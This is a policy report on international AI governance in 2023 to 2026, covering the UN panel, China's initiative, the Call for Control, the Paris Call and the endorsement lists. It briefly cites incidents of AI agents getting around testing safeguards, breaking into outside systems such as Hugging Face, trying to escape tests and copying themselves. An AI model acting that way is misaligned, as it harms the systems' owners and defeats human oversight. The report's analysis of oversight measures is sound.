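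The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. Their summary can record disagreement, so the participants do not have to negotiate a common position.

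Suppose the panel reports that several models can now find serious software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. At the Dialogue, a minister from a country with no safety institute could ask what this means for her hospitals, and other governments could offer tests or training, but nobody there would have the authority to require a developer to do anything.

The United States let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus, but six months later, in February 2026, it voted against appointing the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay also against, and the panel was still able to start work. However, the United States has the most frontier developers. Its companies hold much of the evidence the panel would want, such as unpublished test results, and the panel has no power to demand it.

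### China's initiative and its talks with Washington

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It sets out China's own position, which Beijing invites other countries to support.

Some of China's proposals would fit easily into a Western text. China calls for AI to remain under human control, for risk-based testing and assessment, and for measures to prevent terrorists from misusing it. It also asks developers to make their systems more predictable and easier to explain.

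The initiative also strongly emphasizes sovereignty and equality between states. It calls for all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have the right to develop and use AI, and for suppliers to respect the laws of the countries where people use their AI. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' development. In this view, a government can threaten safe AI development by cutting off another country's chips, as well as by releasing a dangerous model.

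China also supports discussing an international institution for AI within the UN. In July 2025, before the 2026 calls, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China has put more weight on access for developing countries than on inspecting laboratories. An American official could fairly ask whether an organisation based in Shanghai would examine Chinese developers as closely as foreign ones.

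The two powers have also talked directly about AI, starting with a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow, but it dealt with a military danger that the Assembly had left out of its resolutions.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Washington in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

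The incident channel may be the more useful of the two. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation, but the US government could give one only if the company noticed the break-in and reported it. The channel also would not prevent the break-in itself. *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel* (2026), from the French technology site Developpez, reports that both governments have rejected calls to slow down development for the sake of safety.

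### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is under 300 words, excluding signatures. Its 22 signatories represent 20 states, since two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission.

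The leaders first point to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". This refers to incidents that summer, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The leaders then state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Their three requests, each addressed to a different group, do not include a pause or a slowdown, although several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace that month.

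#### What companies should do

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.

"Mandatory" is an odd word to use in a request to companies, because only governments can make testing mandatory for the whole industry. A company can require its own staff to test every model, but it can drop that requirement when a competitor is about to release something better. The leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring tests, though they may have meant to signal support for one without committing their parliaments to it.

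They were more helpful on access, calling for qualified evaluators to have enough of it "to assess risks". The White House commitments of 2023 had left this point open. An evaluator who has only the finished chatbot can test what an ordinary user might get from it. She needs a version without the safety filters to find out what a thief could do with stolen model weights, and she probably needs a model's logs to find out why it tried to escape from a test. The wording gives her a basis for requesting all of these, though the company would still decide whether to agree.

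#### What governments should do

Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

Shared reporting could help because developers may run into the same problem. If one company's agents found a way out of a widely used test environment, a report could let other companies close the gap before their own agents found it. The leaders did not define a serious incident or suggest how soon anyone should report one. A report three months after an incident would be useful to researchers but too late for a company running the same test the week it happened.

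The request about expertise addresses developing countries' complaint at the summits that rules on frontier AI are written by and for the countries that build it. Kenya and South Africa were among the states that endorsed the call. The leaders also say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

#### An international institution

The third request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification (checking that a developer or government has done what it claims), and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

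These functions could work together as follows. Suppose governments agree on a threshold for models that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The institution publishes a standard test for this ability. A developer runs the test on a new model and reports that the model failed to break in. Independent experts repeat the test with the model's safeguards switched off, and the model succeeds. The institution then calls governments together to discuss responses, such as protecting vulnerable networks or asking the developer to delay the release.

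At Seoul, ministers had planned proposals on thresholds but had not said what should happen when a model crossed one. Under the Call for Control, governments would at least meet, but the leaders left open what the meeting could decide and who would set the thresholds. The institution would depend heavily on the countries where frontier developers work. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, and without their cooperation the institution might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only after its release.

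Stubb's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He told Politico that he would personally prefer a similar body within the UN, according to DCNews' Romanian-language report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre thought the G7 and G20 might be better places to pursue it because they are smaller and more focused.

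The comparison with nuclear energy has limits. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto drives that fit in a bag. Inspectors would still have something physical to look for, because training a frontier model requires large data centres, which are hard to hide. But they would also need to establish what a model could do, and tests for that are much less settled than methods for measuring enriched uranium.

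Other designs were already under discussion. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body led by the United States. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, raised the idea of a "technology stability" board with other leaders (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators and makes recommendations that they put into national rules. A version for AI would be easier to set up than an inspectorate, but most countries have no AI regulator for it to coordinate.

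#### The response at the UN

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call and supported exploring an institution with the same three functions, according to Hindustan Times. Trump took the opposite position, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The next day, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. Karadeglija reported that it was to hear from major AI companies and from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on the dangers of AI. Unlike the Assembly, the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council is unlikely to create an institution that either one opposes.

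### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Seven weeks after the Call for Control, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives, researchers and officials, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the participants included the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, none of whose countries is on the published list of signatories. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call.

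The main difference from the Call for Control is that companies also signed the declaration. Leaders had asked developers in September to accept outside testing, and ten companies signed a version of that request in November. The declaration has three parts and also includes commitments for governments and researchers.

#### A common way of evaluating models

In the first part, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would build on existing frameworks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. The signatories want it to focus on two groups of dangers:

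- misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- risks from models that act more independently or do not behave as intended, including loss of control

They recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing bodies cooperate, has a role in making methods and results easier to compare. Like the G7's similar plan of May 2026, the commitment does not set a common test or scale.

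The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. According to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, this "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A researcher could use the repository to check whether two companies gave their models the same hacking test, and whether one allowed its model far more attempts.

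This would restore some of the openness that the White House accord of September left out, but how much depends on what counts as "non-sensitive". There are good reasons not to publish the steps by which a model helped someone design a pathogen. But a company might also consider it sensitive that its model had failed a test at all, and readers of the repository could not tell what was missing.

#### Responsibility according to role

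In the second part, the signatories accept that everyone involved in AI is responsible and accountable according to their role. They "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The commitment covers a model's whole life and includes oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

That is unusually firm language for a pledge, but its effect depends on where a company operates. If a national authority has adopted demanding standards, a signatory that broke them would also break its pledge, and quite possibly the law. In a country with no such standards, the company has nothing to comply with. A government can therefore strengthen this commitment by recognising a good standard.

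Developers of advanced models make four more specific promises, as ABC Color reports:

- to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the systems
- to establish mechanisms for interrupting the systems' operation
- to strengthen their internal oversight

The shutdown mechanisms attracted the most attention. They could be fairly simple for a model that runs on a company's own servers. The company might stop a group of agents that had started attacking a website, cancel their access to its computers and keep the logs for investigators. Shutdown would be harder if the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere or stolen passwords that still worked.

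A model whose weights are public may be impossible to shut down completely. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have both released model weights, and people who have downloaded them can keep running the models whatever the developer does. Hugging Face could remove a dangerous model from its platform, but it could not delete the copies on users' machines. Safety for these signatories depends much more on testing before release.

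Policymakers promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. If a Dutch company used a model built in the United States to manage deliveries, and the model disrupted hospitals in Norway, the hospitals would want to know whether to sue the developer or the Dutch company, and in which country. Clear rules would help the hospitals recover their losses and give companies the legal certainty that the signatories mention. Because the promise is only to clarify responsibility, a government could keep it with rules that were generous to developers.

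#### Early warning and whistleblowers

In the third part, on information sharing, the signatories agree to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes one aim as "to prevent cascading systemic risks". The signatories will also study creating a specific mechanism for international cooperation. This is more cautious than the Call for Control, in which leaders described what a new institution might do.

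A warning is most valuable before anyone fully understands the incident. A company that sees its agents probing outside systems can warn other developers the same day and send a full account a month later. It has reasons to wait, because an early warning may be wrong and a correct one may hurt its share price. An agreement on what to report, and when, would make it harder for companies to justify staying silent.

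Governments also plan to open secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer who knows that her company ignored a failed test could then tell an official without going to the press. This is one of the more original parts of the Paris Call because it does not depend on companies reporting themselves. But a confidential channel only protects her while her identity stays secret. If her employer identified and dismissed her, she would need a law that let her challenge the dismissal, which the declaration cannot provide.

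#### The companies and civil society groups that signed

| Signatory | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | American developer of frontier models |
| Black Forest Labs | German developer of image models |
| Cohere | Canadian developer of models for businesses |
| Domyn | Italian developer of models for regulated industries |
| Hugging Face | Platform for sharing models and datasets |
| Microsoft | American software and cloud company |
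| Mistral AI | French developer of general-purpose models |
| OpenAI | American developer of frontier models |
| Sakana AI | Japanese research company |
| Synthesia | British company that makes AI-generated video |
| LawZero | Bengio's non-profit organisation for research on safer AI |
| SaferAI | French non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management |
| AI Safety Connect | Organisation that brings diplomats and AI safety experts together |
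| Ifri | French think tank on international relations |

The ten companies that signed the Paris Call include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in the summer's best-known incident. European developers are well represented, but Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Only two of the six companies that had signed the White House accord, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the call. Several signatories make specialised products or smaller models, so the call covers less of the frontier than ten signatures suggest.

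The official copies of the declaration differ in one detail. In the Canadian copy, the participants want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's copy adds "verification". The difference may only be a leftover from drafting, but it is worth resolving because verification is how outsiders could check progress on the other subjects.

### How the two calls differ

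| Subject | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | Political leaders only | Political leaders, companies and civil society groups |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | A common framework for evaluation |
| Independent evaluators | Sufficient access to assess risks | Developers make evaluation easier |
| Test results | No specific request | Non-sensitive findings in a public repository |
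| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Early warning and reporting |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | No shared limits on risk |
| Shutdown mechanisms | None | Developers establish them |
| Whistleblowers | None | Governments open confidential channels |
| Liability for large-scale harm | None | Policymakers clarify it |
| International body | UN members explore an institution | Signatories study a cooperation mechanism |

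The Paris Call gives more detail about companies' daily work, while the Call for Control is more ambitious about what should happen between governments. The most important gap in the Paris Call is its lack of limits, because the signatories could build an excellent common test and still disagree about which result should prevent a release.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

CeSIA, the French safety group that said the Paris Call lacked teeth, had already helped to organise a stricter appeal in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", which are uses or behaviours of AI that nobody should permit under any circumstances. The Paris Call falls short of that standard even if every signatory keeps its promises. Stanciuc also points out the absence of shared risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the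 French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

Governments need a common way of measuring danger before they can agree on some red lines. A limit on "dangerous hacking ability", for example, means little if each country tests for it differently. But other red lines don't need precise measurement. Governments could agree now that no company should knowingly let a model copy itself onto other people's computers, and leave the harder cases until the tests improve.

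Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, has a different complaint. He told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, as voluntary standards had failed before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Canada has an additional problem because it funds some of the signatories' work. It had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, and it is putting $150 million into Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. A regulator at some distance from the government would be better placed to judge Cohere, though these investments do not show that Ottawa will be lenient.

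AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies the effects of automated systems, objected to the Call for Control and would prefer that governments enforce existing law. This is a serious alternative, particularly in the EU, which already has an AI law and does not need to wait for a new UN institution. It works less well for countries with few relevant laws or little power over foreign developers. Kenya, for example, cannot easily compel an American company to hand over a model for testing, and would benefit from an institution that could arrange access. Governments could do both, though officials negotiating a new body would have less time for enforcement.

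Macron presents voluntary promises as a first step. In an interview with Les Echos, published on the day of the Paris meeting, he said France would push for European regulation and encourage the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. "We are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI", he said, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He was mainly discussing a separate charter on children, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were due to sign the next day. He said the companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before their models reached children. That goes further than the Paris Call, in which developers make outside evaluation easier but do not agree to wait for approval.

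Stubb responds to the absence of the two leading AI powers by arguing that both will eventually see guardrails as in their own interest. This is plausible for dangers that neither can contain alone, such as an AI-designed pathogen or agents that attack systems in both countries. It is less persuasive for rules that might make one of them lose its lead. Even governments that support cooperation may not want the same rules. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer technical exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

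The G20 may be the next opportunity to bring in the United States and China, since both are members. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he wanted AI at the forefront of the group's discussions, much as Støre had hoped in September. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could keep an international institution off the agenda.

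## How does a state endorse a declaration, and who has endorsed what?

A state has endorsed a declaration if it is on the list of endorsing states, and how it gets onto that list depends on who runs the process. A state can help negotiate a declaration and attend the meeting that produces it without endorsing it.

### The ways in

The G7 has seven member states, and the EU also takes part. Its joint statements need every member's agreement, so a single government can block one. Guest countries can't. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) mentions that Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some discussions at the Evian summit as guests.

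When G7 members cannot agree on a joint statement, the chair can issue one in its own name, as France did on 20 October 2026. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had wanted the G7 to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. She told the French Senate that Washington would not join a statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried about bureaucracy. France planned to resume the talks in December. At Evian in June, the G7 leaders had agreed on a joint statement that touched on frontier AI, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports.

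At an AI summit, the host circulates a draft declaration, negotiates changes, collects names and publishes the list. A government that dislikes the result can decline to sign while the others go ahead. The host also decides when to close the list. After the Paris summit of February 2025, the Élysée said more countries might sign in the following hours, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters.

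The sponsors of the two calls of autumn 2026 published them with a first group of endorsers and left them open to further endorsements. A government that joins later accepts the text as it stands, since the negotiations are over. The President of Finland invites other countries' leaders to endorse the Call for Control. Canada's Prime Minister's Office says it will keep updating the list of Paris Call endorsers, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

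At the UN, a state can co-sponsor a draft resolution by putting its name to it before the General Assembly acts. If no state asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the text by consensus. A delegation that dislikes one paragraph can let the resolution pass and read out a statement distancing itself from that paragraph. The American resolution of March 2024 had more than 120 co-sponsors, but its adoption by consensus doesn't mean that all 193 members actively supported it.

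Governments can also join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. Membership is voluntary and signals support for the process as a whole. CAIDP counted 66 member countries and regions in March 2026. The group has met twice in person, both times in Tokyo, and announced its Action Plan 2026 at the second meeting.

Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 38 a year later. Its members include Anthropic, Google, the World Bank and CAIDP. The two bodies are easy to confuse. In June 2025 CAIDP described itself as one of the first civil society members of the Friends Group, but that October Japan's communications ministry announced that CAIDP had joined the Partners' Community.

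### Who decides, and how a state leaves

The executive decides whether to endorse a declaration, usually through the head of government or a minister. On the official list for the Call for Control, most signatories are presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

The official list gives Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, as the EU's signatory. In 2016, in a dispute over a memorandum with Switzerland, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission needs approval from the Council, where member governments sit, before signing even a non-binding text on the EU's behalf. Her signature alone therefore does not establish that the EU has endorsed the call, although several newspapers reported that it had.

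Parliaments rarely vote on whether a state endorses a declaration. Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but the rule does not cover non-binding texts. In the United States, rules in force since September 2023 require the administration to send Congress a non-binding instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee has written to the administration about it. The rules do not require Congress to approve the instrument.

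Legislators can still ask questions. Le Hénanff explained the failed G7 talks at a Senate hearing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out his plans for an international AI agreement to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees.

Leaving a declaration is even less formal than joining one. Treaties often have a withdrawal clause with a notice period, but none of these declarations does. A government could announce that it no longer supports a text or ask the host to remove its name, though no state in the table below appears to have done either. A government can more easily stop acting on the pledge without saying so, which avoids a diplomatic row.

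A country's name also stays on a declaration after its government changes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is still online, under a standard label for documents published by the Sunak Conservative government. The label doesn't cancel the pledge, but readers can't tell from it whether the current government feels committed to it.

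### Who is on which list

The table covers eleven states and the EU. The dates for the last two texts are those of the official lists. The Friends Group has no column because CAIDP gives its size but does not name the countries.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
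| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commission president | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on later lists | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
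| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| All participants | 28 states, EU | 10 states, EU | 27 states, EU | 58 states, EU, African Union Commission | 90 states, 2 organisations | 20 states, Commission president | 6 states |

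Of the twelve, only Canada has a "yes" in every column, though France does too if its later endorsement of the Call for Control counts.

A state missing from a declaration's list of endorsers has not necessarily refused to endorse it. Leaders of the G7 states, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at a small session. India and Kenya are not among its endorsers, but their ministers endorsed the longer ministerial statement the next day. The United States and Britain, by contrast, openly declined to endorse the Paris statement of 2025.

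### China after Bletchley

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including its warning of catastrophic harm, but neither of the Seoul texts. It does not seem to have given a public reason.

The content of the Seoul ministers' statement is unlikely to explain why China did not endorse it. China's own 2023 initiative had called for risk-based testing and for keeping AI out of terrorists' hands, and the ministers had much the same concerns. China may have objected more to who would write the thresholds. It prefers to work through the UN and had criticised exclusive groups, and the safety institutes that would do most of the technical work belonged largely to the United States and its partners. This is a guess, and some names may have changed simply because different ministers attended. Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul ministers' statement, while Mexico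 and New Zealand did the reverse.

China again joined the endorsing states in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi. It did not endorse the Call for Control, even though it also supports discussing an AI institution within the UN. A possible reason is that an institution able to verify what developers do would presumably seek access to Chinese laboratories.

### The American and British refusals in 2025

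The United States and Britain declined the Paris statement on the same day but explained themselves differently. The United States gave no clear reason, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he argued that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and warned other governments against working on AI with authoritarian regimes. Washington had also reportedly objected to the wording on "sustainable and inclusive" AI.

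Britain explained its decision more fully, and national security was only one of its reasons. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that Downing Street also thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, and insisted that the decision had nothing to do with the United States. *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025) reports that another British spokesman said the two sides had been unable to agree on every part of the text. Britain did sign separate commitments on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

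The British explanation fits the Paris statement, which contained little about severe risks. It fits less well with Britain's endorsement a year later of the New Delhi declaration, which names no dangers at all. If weak language on security was reason enough to decline the Paris statement, Britain should have declined this one too. The public record does not establish why Britain treated the two differently. Britain may have held the Paris statement to a higher standard because it made stronger claims about governance, or it may have wanted to avoid a split with Washington, whatever its spokesmen said.

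### Why Washington could endorse New Delhi

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration although its delegate rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The declaration's wording mostly takes note of voluntary initiatives, which made it easier for the United States to endorse than the Paris statement of a year earlier, which had listed "promoting the coordination of international governance" among its priorities.

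China's presence evidently did not keep the United States away, despite Vance's warning. The American position looks fairly consistent across 2026. The administration accepted a text that created no common oversight, then rejected or stayed out of three initiatives that pointed towards it: the G7 group, the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

### November 2026: many talked, six signed

The prime ministers of Japan and Britain and the US Treasury secretary took part in Macron's talks on 9 November, but none of their countries signed the Paris Call. Macron nevertheless posted that "we secured commitments from everyone", in NDTV's translation (*Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). Most of the governments present did not sign the Call, though his post may be a fair account of what people said during the meeting.

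Japan gave the clearest explanation for not endorsing. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government had decided not to sign because it should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Global News mistakenly listed Japan among the first endorsers.

In her post on X that evening, Sanae Takaichi acknowledged the danger, describing loss of control as a security challenge that crosses borders. She also said that Japan would encourage other governments to make effective use of the Hiroshima Process, was reviewing its own AI law and would host an AI summit soon. Japan has a reason to be wary of signing up to a French process when it has its own to promote, though Kihara did not put it that way.

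Britain did not say why it stayed out. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham thanked Macron and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but does not mention the declaration. He had his own plan, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that he hopes the G20 will agree under Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its four aims:

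- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this overlaps with the Paris Call, so Britain probably did not object to the substance. More likely, Burnham wanted to stay uncommitted for a negotiation that includes the United States and China, and signing a text that both had avoided might have made him look less neutral.

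The United States does not seem to have explained its decision not to sign either. Trump had already rejected international control of AI at the UN that September, so signing would have been the more surprising choice.

### Why published counts differ

Some totals include organisations as well as states. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries endorsed the Paris statement, while Katz counted 60 "countries or organizations". Both totals match the Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) list, which names 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission.

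One circulating copy of the AI Action Summit statement lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which is on the Canadian list. The two errors cancel out in the numbering, so checking only the total would not reveal them.

The New Delhi total also grew over time. Early reports gave 88 endorsements and later ones gave 91, both including international organisations as well as countries. India's foreign ministry lists 92, made up of 90 countries and two organisations. Even by this highest count, it would be wrong to say that more than 90 countries endorsed the declaration.

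For the Call for Control, the 22 signatures on the Finnish president's list of 21 September represent 20 states and the European Commission. News outlets counted them in several ways:

| Source | Count | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karadeglija | 20 countries | States only, which matches the official list |
| The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* | Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries | The same 20 states, with Singapore counted separately |
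| Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* | 21 countries and the European Commission | Probably counts Finland twice |
| Hindustan Times | 22 political leaders | Counts signatures |

The Straits Times also called Singapore the only Asian country involved, although its own list includes Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the UAE. France was absent on 21 September, and Stanciuc still listed it among the missing AI powers the next day. France appears only on later lists. Because the text is open to new endorsements, a higher number may be correct for a later date, and a count means little without its date.

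### Does wider participation mean weaker content?

Wider endorsement plausibly weakens a declaration, because each extra government brings another possible objection, and the easiest way to deal with an objection is often to delete the sentence. The Paris and New Delhi texts have the most endorsers of any summit texts and the least content on severe risks. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the tight safety focus and limited participation of Bletchley and Seoul with the Paris summit, which France presented as a counterpart to the UN's climate conferences.

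The pattern disappears among the smaller groups. Ten states and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which names no specific danger. A day later, 27 states and the EU agreed to a far more precise text on biological weapons and loss of control. Twenty-eight states, including both the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which still warned of catastrophic harm. Only six states back the Paris Call, yet it sets no limits on risk. The 20 states behind the Call for Control go further and want governments to meet when a model crosses a threshold.

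All 193 UN members allowed the March 2024 resolution on AI to pass, and it is more specific about testing and labelling than the New Delhi declaration.

The number of endorsers also changed alongside other factors. The two largest summits came after Trump returned to office, and their hosts, France and India, wanted to talk about investment, access and growth. A smaller meeting in New Delhi might have produced much the same text. Which governments take part could matter more than how many, since a group without a major AI power can make demands of developers that it will never have to enforce at home. With only seven texts in the table, many endorsed by the same governments, nobody can confidently separate these explanations.

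## How do the pledges build on one another?

Many of the promises made since 2023 appear in several texts, sometimes in the same words. A text occasionally names the earlier one it builds on. Otherwise, the evidence for a link is the wording, the dates and the overlap in membership.

### Citations and copied wording

The White House linked its commitments to other countries' work from the start. In its fact sheet of 21 July 2023, the administration said it had consulted 20 governments about them, including those of Japan, Britain, India and Kenya. It also said it wanted the commitments to support the AI summit Britain was planning and Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process.

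The G7 published the Hiroshima code just over three months later. Its preamble credits the OECD's AI principles and does not mention the White House, but some of the code's wording is nearly identical to the White House text. Both texts tell testers to consider how AI could "lower barriers to entry" for developing weapons. Both also call for developers to keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The United States helped negotiate the code, so American officials probably brought the wording with them, though the G7 never confirmed this.

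At Seoul in May 2024, the companies copied the White House headings into their own commitments without naming the source. The governments were more open about their sources. In the copy of the Seoul Declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, leaders name the Hiroshima code and then "note" the commitments that companies had just made. A paragraph later, they "welcome" their own Statement of Intent. "Note" is less approving than "welcome", so the leaders could mention the companies' promises without vouching for them.

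Governments also claim links in press releases. Britain said the Seoul commitments built on the consensus reached at Bletchley, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). This is loosely true, because states at Bletchley had said frontier developers have a particular responsibility for testing. But the most important parts of the Seoul commitments, the thresholds and the promise to stop, do not come from the Bletchley Declaration.

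The Paris summit statement of February 2025 acknowledges earlier initiatives but takes no particular practice from any of them. In the copy released by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, the Hiroshima Process appears in a long list that also includes the UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the G20. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. This was the only item of follow-up with a date attached, but RUSI reports that the organisers left it out of the programme.

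The clearest set of citations is in the Paris Call of November 2026. In the Élysée copy, the signatories say that earlier efforts "have laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation" and give five examples:

- the Hiroshima Process
- the Seoul commitments
- the G7 meeting on AI at Evian
- the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026
- the Call for Control

The Evian and Security Council entries refer to meetings, not to lists of promises. The signatories left out both White House texts, although OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the accord six weeks earlier. They also left out the summit that France hosted in 2025. The list follows the word "including", so these omissions don't mean that the signatories rejected anything. Still, the French president, who had let the Seoul deadline pass without follow-up in 2025, cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork in 2026.

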